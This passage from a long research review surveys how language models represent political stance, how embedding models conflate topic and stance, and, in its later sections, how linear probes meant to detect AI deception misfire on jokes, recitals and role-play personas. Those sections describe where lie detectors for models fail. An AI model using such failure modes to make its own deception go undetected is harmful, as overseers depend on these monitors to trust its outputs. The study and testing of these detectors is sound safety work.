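A probe that had only memorised facts about individual lawmakers could not rank news outlets, but outlets have political reputations too, so this result does not rule out a broader version of the objection. Kim and colleagues also applied a probe word by word to essays that Mistral wrote on immigration and abortion. The probe gave liberal readings where an essay presented the case for immigration and conservative readings where it presented the case against. This is closer to measuring a text's stance, but the team showed only examples. The essays also described what each side argues, so the readings followed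 the position under discussion rather than the essay's own.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, fitted probes on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.935. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. Its errors were partly due to the many tweets with no political content.

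In tweets, however, stance again correlates with topic. One of the strongest Republican features that Tam found with a sparse autoencoder responded to attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. One of the strongest Democratic features responded to tweets about voting rights and democracy. The probe may therefore classify many authors by subject alone, and Tam did not test it on held-out topics.

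### Steering essays on nine issues

Steering answers the objection about names better, because the steered essays need not mention a politician. Kim and colleagues added the probes' directions to the most predictive heads while the models wrote about nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change. GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each essay was, and its ratings closely matched the average ratings of ten people on a sample of 21 essays. With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and rating was 0.61 for Llama-2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna.

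The correlation was positive for all nine issues, highest for immigration and abortion and lower for issues such as free speech and trust in science. A direction fitted on names therefore affects what a model writes across a range of subjects. Steering to the left also made essays on gun control and climate change much longer, so its effect was not limited to political stance.

Two further examples show that the direction does not always control the stance towards a particular target. The team gave Llama-2 neutral facts about two events that happened after its training data ended. One was the ADVANCE Act, a US law promoting nuclear energy. The correlation with steering strength was 0.48, but the published texts steered left and right both support the act, though for different reasons. The left-steered text praises it for cutting emissions and helping marginalised communities, and the right-steered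 text for reducing dependence on Russia and China. The other event was a 2023 strike by car workers, and here steering also changed the stance. The left-steered text praises the strikers' solidarity, while the right-steered text calls the strike unnecessary.

These results fit a direction for how liberal or conservative the speaker is at least as well as they fit a direction for support or opposition. Changing the speaker from liberal to conservative changes the stance if the two groups disagree about the target, but changes only the argument if they agree.

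As in earlier cases, steering did not always work where a probe predicted well. Some attention heads in the last third of Llama-2's layers predicted politicians' scores with a correlation of about 0.84, but steering only the heads from layer 22 onwards had no detectable effect. Steering heads in earlier layers gave a correlation of 0.54.

### General and topic-specific neurons

Training a model to take a conservative line on race also affects the positions it takes on the economy, so its political stances are not entirely separate. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in individual neurons, which are units in the model's feed-forward layers. These layers process each token separately.

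The researchers used about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. Each question had a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For each topic, they fine-tuned (trained further) one copy of a model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They then ran the same text through both copies and scored each neuron by how much its activations differed between them. The score was the square root of the average squared difference over all tokens.

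Neurons that scored in the top 5% for all six topics counted as general political neurons. The other neurons in a topic's top 5% counted as specific to that topic. Across two Llama and two Qwen models, general neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons, and those specific to each topic made up about 0.65%. About 87% of each topic's top 5% was therefore shared by all six topics.

To test what these neurons do, the team copied their activations from a right-leaning model into the original model while it answered questions. Copying the general neurons moved answers to the right on every topic. Copying the neurons specific to one topic moved answers mainly on that topic, with small shifts elsewhere.

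Zhang and colleagues then repeated the right-leaning fine-tuning with the general neurons' output weights frozen. They scored each model's stance on each topic from −1 (every answer left-leaning) to 1 (every answer right-leaning), and measured how far the score moved on the five topics not used in training. The table shows the root-mean-square shift, averaged over the six choices of training topic.

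| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen | Reduction from freezing general neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 38% |

The paper describes the reduction as 20% on average. For three of the four models, this matches the drop in points on the stance scale (from 0.63 to 0.42, for example). As a share of the original shift, the reduction is between 33% and 40%. Freezing random neurons barely helped, so the choice of neurons mattered. The models' stance on the training topic still shifted about as much as before.

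Even so, at least 60% of the spillover remained, and freezing more neurons did not remove it. When the team widened the cut-off from the top 5% to the top 25%, the average shift in Llama-3.1-8B rose back to 0.58. The larger set includes all the original general neurons, so training must have caused this shift through the remaining neurons or the attention heads.

The method also does not fully justify the labels "general" and "topic-specific". Squaring the differences discards their sign, so a neuron that becomes more active for conservative answers on race and less active for conservative answers on the economy would count as general. The third axis in the three-axis example behaves this way. Copying activations does not reveal the problem, because the copied activations come from a right-leaning model answering the same question and so already have the correct sign for that topic. Conversely,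 a neuron on the lists for five of the six topics would count as specific to each of the five.

The topics also overlap. Zhang and colleagues' sample question for crime is whether the justice system treats black people less fairly than white people. A model trained on such questions is also trained on race, so some of the spillover comes from learning about a shared subject.

The experiment supports the view that stance is partly shared across topics and partly topic-specific, with a large overlap between topics. It does not show that the two kinds are in separate neurons, and the spillover that remained after freezing suggests that they do not separate cleanly.

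### Four scales instead of one

Left and right each cover several attitudes, and a person or party can hold some without the others. France's National Front, for example, is usually described as far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* to argue for several political scales. They fitted directions for four scales in eight models: equality against markets, global against national outlook, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. Each pair of training statements gave a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic.

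A single left-right probe did reasonably well on new statements from the same collection. Its accuracy dropped on questions from two online political quizzes, while the four specialised probes remained accurate. One direction therefore captures part of what the scales have in common, but it predicts positions on each scale less accurately than the specialised probes do on unfamiliar material.

Hu and colleagues also compared the directions for economic equality and civil authority, which belong to opposite political camps. In Llama3-8B, they correlated at 0.85 in layer 8 and −0.17 in layer 28. The team interprets this as the model mixing the two concepts in early layers and separating them later. But their method finds the direction along which activations vary most, which may not be political. In early layers, left- and right-leaning statements had nearly overlapping activations, so the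 0.85 may reflect something else the two sets of statements share, such as their form. The layer 28 figure is more informative because the activations for left- and right-leaning statements differ by then.

### Bias labels, votes and rewrites

A direction that changes political essays might not affect other political judgements. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2025), Tianyi Zhang fitted directions with the lawmaker prompts and used them to steer Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B on different tasks.

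In one task, the models judged whether 240 statements leaned liberal or conservative. Steering Llama-2 to the left made it label most of them conservative, and steering it to the right made it label most of them liberal, as if it judged bias from its new position. Llama-3.1 mostly moved the other way, labelling more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang suggests that this model treats ideology and perceived bias as the same axis. A simpler possibility is that steering left makes the word "liberal" a more likely answer whatever the statement says. In both Llama-3.1 and Qwen, the direction of the effect also depended on how many heads were steered, so neither pattern is a stable property of the model.

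Simulated votes hardly followed the direction. The models had to predict whether a voter described as liberal or conservative would choose Joe Biden or Donald Trump. They almost always predicted Biden for the liberal. For the conservative, steering to the right produced more Biden votes in Llama-2, shifted Llama-3.1 as expected, and barely changed Qwen. Zhang takes this as a sign that voting relies on partly separate representations. But the prompt states the voter's ideology, which nearly determines the answer. A model unaffected by the steering would still answer correctly, so only the reversed effect in Llama-2 needs explaining.

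In the last task, which Zhang tested only in Llama-2, the model had to rewrite the statements in neutral language. Steering shifted the rewrites in the expected direction, although the model presented every version as neutral. Steering left added a reference to "systemic oppression" to a rewrite about transgender pupils, while steering right made the rewrite incoherent.

In a thesis that extends this work, Zhang (2026) acknowledges that DW-NOMINATE scores are closely tied to party. Zhang argues that if a direction fitted on politicians' names also works on statements and images, the model must combine identity, party and ideology in one dimension. That would explain why the probes transfer so widely, but a high reading could then come from any of the three, so the direction would be a poor measure of a text's stance alone.

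### Stance towards a conversation partner

Stance can also mean an attitude toward the person one is talking to. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried to control how warm or distant a fictional texting partner is by changing a single neuron in Qwen3.5-4B. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages and looked for neurons whose activations differed between the two.

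They chose neuron 7515 in layer 9. Three language models rated the replies for distance on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which had been steered. The average rose from about 1.1 without steering to between 2.6 and 3.0 with it. Equally strong changes to three random neurons in the same layer gave averages from 1.2 to 2.0. Switching the direction of steering between messages made the character alternate between warm and cool.

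Four neurons from a public catalogue of steering recipes did worse than the chosen one. The researchers wanted to change the character's attitude, but a neuron labelled "Partner" mostly changed the topic by making the character use words such as "partner". The chosen neuron also had side effects. When asked for 9 times 6, the unsteered character answered correctly in all three trials. The steered character did so in one and avoided the question in the other two, once with "Who cares about math". Steering it towards a detached attitude had also affected whether it answered at all. The study did not examine political stance, but it shows that a neuron that shifts an attitude can also change other behaviour.

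### The user's politics and the answer's politics

A chatbot may also represent its user's politics, which can differ from the stance of its answer. A Republican who asks for the best case for public health insurance should get an answer that leans left, but sycophancy would make the answer's stance depend on the user's politics.

Tam fitted a probe in Llama 3.1 to identify the party of a tweet's author, then added the probe's direction while the model continued a short prompt or answered a question. The results show that this partisan direction can influence what the model writes. Tam presents it as a mechanism by which models tailor answers to their users, but the experiments involve no users, so they do not show that the model infers a user's party during a conversation or that its answers then follow that inference.

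The steering results show that the direction affects more than political position. Tam tested 150 politically contested prompts and published a selection of the outputs. Continuations of "Medicare for All would" described fairer and more effective care when the model was steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when it was steered right. But with "Repealing Obamacare would", both continuations opposed repeal and differed mainly in whom they cited. Steering also produced invented quotations attributed to real politicians. On the apparently neutral question of where to move in the United States, it changed the recommendations from cities such as Portland and Seattle to cities such as Oklahoma City and Omaha. Answers to questions about cars and home energy were largely unaffected.

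Removing the direction did not reliably make the output neutral. With it removed, the model described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care. Tam suggests that partisanship may be encoded in more than one direction, or that later layers may restore it.

To test whether the model represents the user's politics separately from the answer's stance, researchers would need to have Republican and Democratic users each ask for arguments for and against the same policy. If the two are separate, a probe for the user's politics should give the same reading whichever side the answer takes, and a probe for the answer's stance should not depend on who asks. The work on emotions in Claude suggests taking readings on both speakers' turns, because it found that the same directions represented emotion whoever was speaking. If politics works the same way, a conservative reading during the user's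 message would describe the user, and one during the reply would describe the answer.

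## Support and attack in text embeddings

A search engine can use an embedding model to turn each document into a single vector, or list of numbers, in advance. It then embeds each query and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. Someone looking for the case against a congestion charge needs documents that discuss the charge and oppose it, but the search ranks documents by one similarity score that mixes topic and stance.

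### Why relevance favours topic

In the three-axis example, the supportive and critical texts about the vaccine rule, (3, 1, 0.5) and (3, −1, −0.5), have a cosine of 0.76 because the large topic value they share outweighs their opposite stances. The supportive texts about the two topics have a cosine of −0.80. A search for texts similar to the supportive vaccine text would therefore return the critical one first, even though axis 2 separates support from criticism perfectly.

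Developers usually train embedding models contrastively, by raising the similarity between a query and a document that answers it and lowering the query's similarity to other documents. If most of the other documents are about something else, the model can pick out the right one by topic alone. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, point out that such tasks reward a model for placing texts on the same topic close together, whether or not the same person could endorse both.

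In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models scored the negation as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored the two equally.

*I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) reports the same problem in arguments from the debate website Kialo. In a widely used embedding model, pairs of arguments that agreed had almost the same distribution of similarity scores as pairs that disagreed. When the researchers searched politicians' tweets for "Abortion is healthcare", the closest matches included several saying that abortion is not healthcare.

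Queries that take no side can also give lopsided results. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested six search systems on a collection with equal numbers of supporting and opposing arguments. Between 55% and 66% of the relevant arguments the systems found were supportive, perhaps because supporters repeat more of a claim's wording.

### Asking for one side of an argument

Some newer embedding models accept an instruction along with the query, so a user can ask for a particular stance. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested whether three such models follow the instruction. Each query combined an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", with a claim. The table sorts the four texts from the start of the report by how well they answer a request for statements rejecting the congestion charge.

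| | Requested stance | Opposite stance |
|---|---|---|
| Right topic | Correct: The congestion charge hits people who cannot afford to live near their work. | Hard negative: The congestion charge has made the centre a pleasure to walk in. |
| Wrong topic | Semi-hard negative: The vaccine rule takes a decision away from parents. | Easy negative: The vaccine rule keeps children out of hospital. |

For each query, the researchers took as many of the top results as there were correct arguments in the collection. Precision is the share of these results that were correct. Supporting and attacking arguments were about equally common in the main test, so a model that identified every topic but did not distinguish stance would score about 0.5.

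Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models, scored 0.597 without further training. On-topic arguments with the wrong stance made up 39.7% of its results, and off-topic arguments made up less than 1%. About 60% of its on-topic results therefore had the requested stance, only a little better than chance.

Sparacino and colleagues also tried a reranker, a model that reads the query and document together and reorders the results. It reduced wrong-stance results only from 39.7% to 38.5%. The embedding model may make these errors because it summarises each document separately, without access to the query, but reading the two texts together is evidently not enough to prevent them if a model has learned to look for relevance.

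### What contrastive training changed

The researchers then trained the models on examples in which the right answer had the requested stance and the wrong answer was an argument with the opposite stance on the same claim. The table shows the results for Qwen3-Embedding-8B before and after this training, as percentages of the retrieved arguments. All the test instructions were new to the model.

| Test collection | Correct | Right topic, wrong stance | Wrong topic, right stance |
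|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out claims from the training collection | 59.7 → 95.0 | 39.7 → 2.0 | 0.5 → 2.5 |
| Validation arguments written by GPT-5 | 62.8 → 84.9 | 28.9 → 1.5 | 5.6 → 12.9 |
| Main evaluation set, 750 claims | 62.8 → 82.4 | 33.5 → 3.9 | 2.3 → 11.7 |
| AVeriTeC, real-world claims | 53.1 → 65.0 | 33.0 → 3.0 | 9.3 → 29.2 |
| Brain tumour treatments, 14 claims | 66.6 → 63.9 | 19.3 → 3.7 | 12.3 → 32.4 |

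Results with the wrong stance nearly disappeared, but off-topic results with the right stance became more common in every collection. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse. The name is too strong for most of the collections, where the gain in matching stance far outweighed the loss in matching topic. Precision fell only on the small medical collection.

They attribute the collapse to the training examples. The right and wrong answers in each example were about the same claim, so topic could not help tell them apart. Training also included some off-topic wrong answers, because the method treats the documents for other queries in the same batch as wrong answers. The collapse therefore reflects the balance between same-topic and off-topic wrong answers rather than a complete absence of off-topic ones.

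The wording of the arguments may also have contributed. In the published examples about Shakespeare and Atlantis, every argument opens by declaring the claim true or false, usually with "The claim is true because" or "The claim is false because". A model could learn to match "disproving" with "false" and make little use of the reasoning. This shortcut would work well on new claims from the same collection, but it would also favour off-topic arguments that open the same way.

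### Deleting words from the query

Sparacino and colleagues deleted words from a query one at a time and recorded how the query's similarity to an argument changed, to find out which words matter. For example, the query might be "Find evidence refuting: The congestion charge reduces traffic", and the argument might support the charge. The changes below are invented.

| Deleted words | Change in similarity, ignoring sign |
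|---|---|
| "Find" and "evidence", added together | 0.03 |
| "refuting" | 0.24 |
| The words of the claim, added together | 0.48 |

One measure, directional impact, keeps the sign of the change caused by removing the stance word. Here it is +0.24, because the query without "refuting" is no longer limited to the opposing side, so the supportive argument matches it better. Another measure, the claim's share of the total change, is 0.48 out of 0.75, or 64%.

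The invented values match the averages for the trained Qwen model on held-out claims. Before training, deleting the stance word raised the similarity to wrong-stance arguments by only about 0.04, and the claim's share was 75%. After training, the model was clearly more sensitive to the stance word.

The researchers interpret the fall in the claim's share as a sign that training shifted the model's capacity from topic to stance. But the share can fall even if the claim's words have as much effect as before. If the claim's words had the same total effect of 0.48 before training and the instruction's words had an effect of 0.16, the claim's share would also have been 75%. Training would then have made the model more sensitive to stance without changing its sensitivity to topic. The increase in off-topic results is better evidence that topic now counts for less in the ranking.

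Word deletion also cannot show how the model arranges stance and topic internally. Cosine similarity is a single number calculated from two long vectors, so many arrangements would produce the same changes. If deleting "refuting" has little effect, the query's vector may contain no information about stance, or it may contain some that has little effect on the cosine. Sparacino and colleagues acknowledge that their measures use only inputs and outputs, and that a deletion can change the result by breaking the query's grammar.

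### Restoring the balance

The team tried to repair the loss of topic by first balancing the wrong answers, so that a third had only the wrong stance, a third had only the wrong topic and a third had both wrong. They then replaced half of the wrong-stance answers with arguments that Gemini 3.5 Flash had rewritten to reverse their stance while keeping most of the words. In one original argument, the claim of an advanced civilisation in Atlantis is false because there is no archaeological evidence for it. In the rewritten version, the claim is true because the lack of evidence does not disprove it.

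On the main evaluation set, the balanced examples reduced off-topic results with the right stance from 11.7% to 9.8%, and adding the inverted arguments reduced them to 7.8%. The rate was 2.3% before any training, so the two steps undid about 40% of the increase from training. Wrong-stance results rose from 3.9% to 6.2%, but precision improved slightly, from 0.824 to 0.845.

Even with the inverted arguments, the model could still use the opening phrases as a shortcut. The two versions share most of their words, so "the claim is true" and "the claim is false" are among the few differences between them, which makes these phrases more useful as a cue. Testing the model on arguments without such openings would show how much it relies on them.

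The smaller models gained less from these changes. With both changes, wrong-stance results rose from 12.4% after the first round of training to 23.2% in BGE-Large, and from 17.5% to 31.4% in Instructor-XL. Sparacino and colleagues suggest that these models lack the capacity to maintain both distinctions. The models also differ from Qwen in design and earlier training, so size may not be the only reason.

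Adding some keyword matching to the Qwen search produces the same trade-off. On the main evaluation set, a 10% weight on keywords reduced off-topic results with the right stance from 7.8% to 5.8% but raised wrong-stance results from 6.2% to 8.3%, and precision barely changed.

### Earlier attempts to train the separation

In *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, Allaway and McKeown (2020) trained word vectors to represent connotations that reveal a writer's attitude. They note that "the people opposed gun control" leaves the writer's view open, while adding "selfish" before "people" reveals it. The vectors improved stance detection when there were few labelled examples.

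Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *TATA*, trained two separate embedding layers. The topic-aware layer learned to place texts on the same topic closer together than texts on different topics, using 100,000 news passages, each paired with a similar passage from another website. The topic-agnostic layer learned to place texts with the same stance close together, whatever their topic, using passages labelled for stance. A classifier that combined the two layers achieved an F-score of 77.1 on topics absent from the stance training data, compared with 72.3 for an earlier system.

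The topic-agnostic layer still receives the topic as part of its input, because stance depends on the target. Training discourages the layer from retaining topic information but does not guarantee its removal, and a better F-score would not show that it had been removed. Fitting a topic probe on the layer's output would test this more directly.

Ghafouri and colleagues trained a single embedding for both purposes and found the trade-off two years before the argument-retrieval study. They measured the distance between the similarity distributions of agreeing and disagreeing pairs, where 0 means the distributions are identical. On debates the model had not seen, light training, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, raised this distance from 0.004 to 0.44. The correlation between the model's similarity scores and people's ratings of general similarity fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80.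 Training all the weights raised the distance to 0.71 but lowered the correlation to 0.63.

### Stance that a similarity score hides

An embedding can contain information about stance and still fail to measure agreement. Blair and colleagues showed both with data from online platforms where people write opinions and vote on other people's statements. Participants approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. To see whether stance or wording was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 875 opinions twice, once reversing the stance but keeping the vocabulary, and once keeping the stance but changing the vocabulary.

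The best of four embedding models placed the version with the same stance closer only 48.3% of the time. The other three did so 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3% of the time, far below chance, so their scores mostly depended on wording. On their own, these results might suggest that the embeddings hardly represent stance.

One of the opinions argued that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Its unmodified embedding had a similarity of 0.87 to the version with the reversed stance and 0.82 to the version with the same stance. The researchers then used people's votes on that topic to find a few directions that predicted approval, and compared the embeddings only along those directions. The similarity to the reversed version fell to −0.74, and the similarity to the same-stance version rose to 0.99. The researchers had not changed the embedding model, so the information that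 separates the two versions must already have been in its vectors. Dropping the topic axis in the three-axis example has a similar effect, changing the cosine between the supportive and critical vaccine texts from 0.76 to −1.

Blair and colleagues report that, where votes on a topic were available, this simple projection predicted preferences better than retraining the whole embedding model. But votes may also reflect values other than the stance in question, and each projection was specific to one topic, so the result does not show that one stance direction works across topics. The transfer tests on political probes examined that question in generative models.

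Other simple methods recover information that plain similarity obscures. Cao gave more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations, which improved recognition of negation without changing the models. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a stance classifier that compares a text's embedding with the average embeddings of texts for and against the same topic. This is close to the difference-in-means method.

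Zhao and colleagues adjusted embeddings using the phrase that specified the requested perspective, such as "supports" or "opposes", and the average success rate rose only from 44.3% to 46.4%. This small gain is weak evidence about how much stance the vectors contain, because the formula subtracts the part of each vector that lies along the phrase's embedding instead of keeping it.

For the same reason, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's 39.7% rate of wrong-stance results does not show that its vectors lack information about stance. To test whether they contain it, researchers could fit a probe on the unmodified model's vectors for arguments about some claims and test it on arguments about others. They would first have to remove openings such as "The claim is false because", or the probe could succeed by detecting those words alone.

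## Endorsing a statement versus quoting, reciting or joking

People often repeat statements they reject. Someone who writes the racist remark "Jews are born greedy" is committed to the claim. Someone whose reply begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" is not, although the reply has the same subject and contains every word of the remark. Philosophers of language say that the first writer uses the words and the second mentions them. Actors who speak a villain's lines and players in a game of absurd answers are not committed to their words either. A measure of stance that ignores commitment will attribute the remark to the person condemning it.

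### Replies that quote what they condemn

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs like this one from existing collections of hateful or misleading posts and the replies that oppose them. On average, a post and its reply shared more than three consecutive words. The systems tested are now old, so their error rates are outdated, but the deception probes discussed below make similar mistakes.

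When asked whether each text used or mentioned the harmful words, GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation for uses. GPT-3.5 made this mistake in only 7% and 8% of cases, but it mistook half of the misleading posts for mentions.

A moderator would instead ask whether a text is hateful or misleading. On that question, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the replies to hate speech and 10% of the replies to misinformation. Perspective, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech and missed 37% of the hateful posts. GPT-4 flagged replies more often when it had also mistaken them for uses (15.8%, compared with 4.5% of the others).

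Wording seems to have caused many of these errors. Replies about vaccines were more likely to be labeled misinformation if they contained terms such as "mRNA" and "DNA", and less likely if they contained "fake" or "lies". GPT-4 also flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, compared with 10% of those that did not. However, only about 20 replies had quotation marks, and Gligorić and colleagues note that people tend to quote the most severe language word for word.

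A longer prompt fixed much of the problem. It defined use and mention, stated that mentioning hateful words does not make a text hateful, gave worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 then wrongly flagged 1.6% of the replies to hate speech and 4.2% of the replies to misinformation. It still caught 78% of the hateful posts, down from 80%, and 90% of the misleading ones, down from 92%. Since only the prompt had changed, GPT-4 must already have been able to draw the distinction in most cases, but it made little use of this ability by default. Similarly, the vectors of the embedding models in the previous section contained information about stance that the similarity score obscured.

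### Training examples for deception probes

A lie, a joke and a line from a play can all be the same false sentence, so detecting deception also requires knowing whether the speaker is asserting it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced two probes that later researchers have tested further. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two probes' training examples differ.

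The researchers trained the instructed-pairs probe on true scientific facts, each presented once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They left out the last five tokens of each fact, so the remaining words could still have led to a true or a false ending. The probe learned to distinguish the two conditions from activations on identical words, so neither topic nor wording can predict the label. But the label always matches the instruction, and none of the statements is false. The probe may therefore respond to anything that a request for dishonesty changes, such as whether the model is about to play a role.

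The role-play probe learned to predict whether the model's answer was honest or deceptive. It used short scenes in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. In one, an exhausted employee with no holiday left tells a manager that they are ill.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that role-play of this kind reliably involves deception. An actor or a novelist says false things to an audience that knows they are fictional, and a model playing a character may be doing the same. Smith and colleagues also asked several models to rate how plausible they found the scenarios in MASK, a benchmark for lying, as real instructions. All except Gemma rated most groups of scenarios as much less plausible than a control set. If models treat such scenes as fiction, the "deceptive" training examples are recitals,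 and a probe fitted on them may detect acting rather than deception.

### Jokes, recitals and translations

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested both probes on harmless texts that resemble deception. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, followed its instructions openly in every case, so each response counted as honest and every response flagged as deceptive was a false positive.

| Task | What the model had to do | Responses flagged as deceptive |
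|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Complete a fact ironically | 87–100% |
| "Wrong answers only" | Complete a fact with something absurd, as a game | 87–100% |
| Recital | Speak a character's false excuse as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | Complete a fact as a 14th-century farmer | 4% by the instructed-pairs probe, 96% by the role-play probe |
| Alien | Complete a fact as a newcomer to Earth | Under 36% |
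| Paraphrase | Reword a character's lie | Under 36% |
| Translation | Translate a character's lie into Spanish | Under 36% |

Another set of counterfactual prompts also gave rates between 87% and 100%. The role-play probe flagged more responses than the instructed-pairs probe on every task.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes do not detect an intention to deceive. They suggest that the probes respond to role-play, incorrect information or the subject of deception. The high rates for jokes and recitals support their conclusion, but the low rates make it harder to say what the probes detect.

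The recited excuse and the translated one are both false and both someone else's words, so falsehood alone cannot explain why the probes flagged the recital far more often. In the recital, the model speaks as the character, whereas a translator visibly passes on another person's words, and the probes may be sensitive to this second kind of mention. But the published translation ends with a comment in English about preserving the tone, and the published paraphrase has comments before and after it. The researchers averaged each probe's score over the whole response, so neutral comments could have lowered the average. Testing translations without comments, and recitals with them, would help to separate these explanations.

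Another possible explanation is that the instructed-pairs probe could be detecting whether the speaker, real or imaginary, believes the words, regardless of whether the listener knows the speaker is joking. The probe flagged 4% of the peasant's answers and at least 87% of the answers in the "wrong answers only" game. A medieval farmer might have believed the peasant's false answer that the human eye can see evil spirits in the dark, whereas a player of the game knows that the answer is wrong. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the peasant's answers, so this explanation cannot hold for both probes.

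The alien task is weaker evidence because the alien's answers aren't necessarily false. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

The rates also do not show whether the probes would score a lie higher than a joke, because all the test responses were honest. A probe that flags nearly every joke is of little use for detecting lies, but a different cut-off might still separate the two. The sarcasm results have the same limitation as the sarcasm triplets discussed earlier, since the ironic completions differ from ordinary text in more than the speaker's attitude.

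### When role-play counts as lying

Suppose a model playing a medieval physician denies that bleeding weakens a feverish patient. Gupta and colleagues label a comparable answer from a peasant character as honest, because the model is visibly playing a part. Von Klinski and colleagues would label the physician's answer a lie, because they define lying as contradicting what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They use this definition because the user reads the same misinformation whatever the model's reason for writing it. A probe that passes one of these tests will tend to fail the other, so the choice between them depends on whether a developer wants to detect false content or insincerity.

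The team wrote prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with reality, including a flat-earther, a *Star Trek* citizen and a phrenologist. Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, answered 1,486 factual questions both as the ordinary assistant and as the relevant persona. In this setup, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The team therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt, as if the model had given both in character.

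A separate test examined obedience. The instructions require the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. The table shows AUROCs for Llama, with correct answers as the positive examples.

| Training examples | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | True answer breaks the format |
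|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenes | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The team's own examples | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When both answers followed the persona prompt, the instructed-pairs probe fell below chance and the role-play probe weakened. The probe in the fourth row stayed stable, probably because its training answers also shared a prompt. But it almost always scored the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient correct one. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training a model to be honest makes dishonesty resemble disobedience in the model's activations.

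Another test measured whose belief a probe follows. In the prompt, a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and the reply may agree or disagree with her. The instructed-pairs method scored 0.747 on Llama and 0.883 on Gemma 4, but 0.179 on Gemma 3. The same training examples therefore produced probes that mostly followed arithmetic in Llama and Gemma 4 but mostly followed Nora's belief in Gemma 3.

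### A probe trained on conflicting instructions

To separate truth from obedience, the researchers added examples in which following the instruction means giving the wrong answer. In one, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set contains both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. It also includes simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. The researchers read the activation at the marker that ends the assistant's turn.

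On Llama, the new probe scored 0.98 on the persona answers under either arrangement. It scored 1.000 on the tests of obedience and private belief, and on a third test in which earlier rounds of a game had made false answers more likely. The persona scores are stronger evidence, because the training examples contained no personas, whereas the researchers designed those examples to remove the confounds in the other three tests.

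Changing where the probe was read improved the persona results more than the new examples did. An older probe, trained on plain factual statements and read at the last word, scored 0.607 when both answers followed the persona prompt. A probe of the same kind read at the end of the turn scored 0.898. Using a conversation format left the score about the same, at 0.885, and adding the conflicting instructions raised it to 0.975. The conflicting instructions also caused nearly all the improvement on the obedience test, where the score rose from 0.105 to 1.000.

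On the two Gemma models, the new probe's average on the persona answers ranged from 0.900 to 0.988. It still performed poorly on fictional worlds, with an AUROC of only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from *Harry Potter* when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models train on so much text about these worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one.

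Unknown confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe that uses replies to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on obedience, private belief and likelihood, but it scored 0.171 when both answers came after the persona prompt.

### Falsehood without commitment

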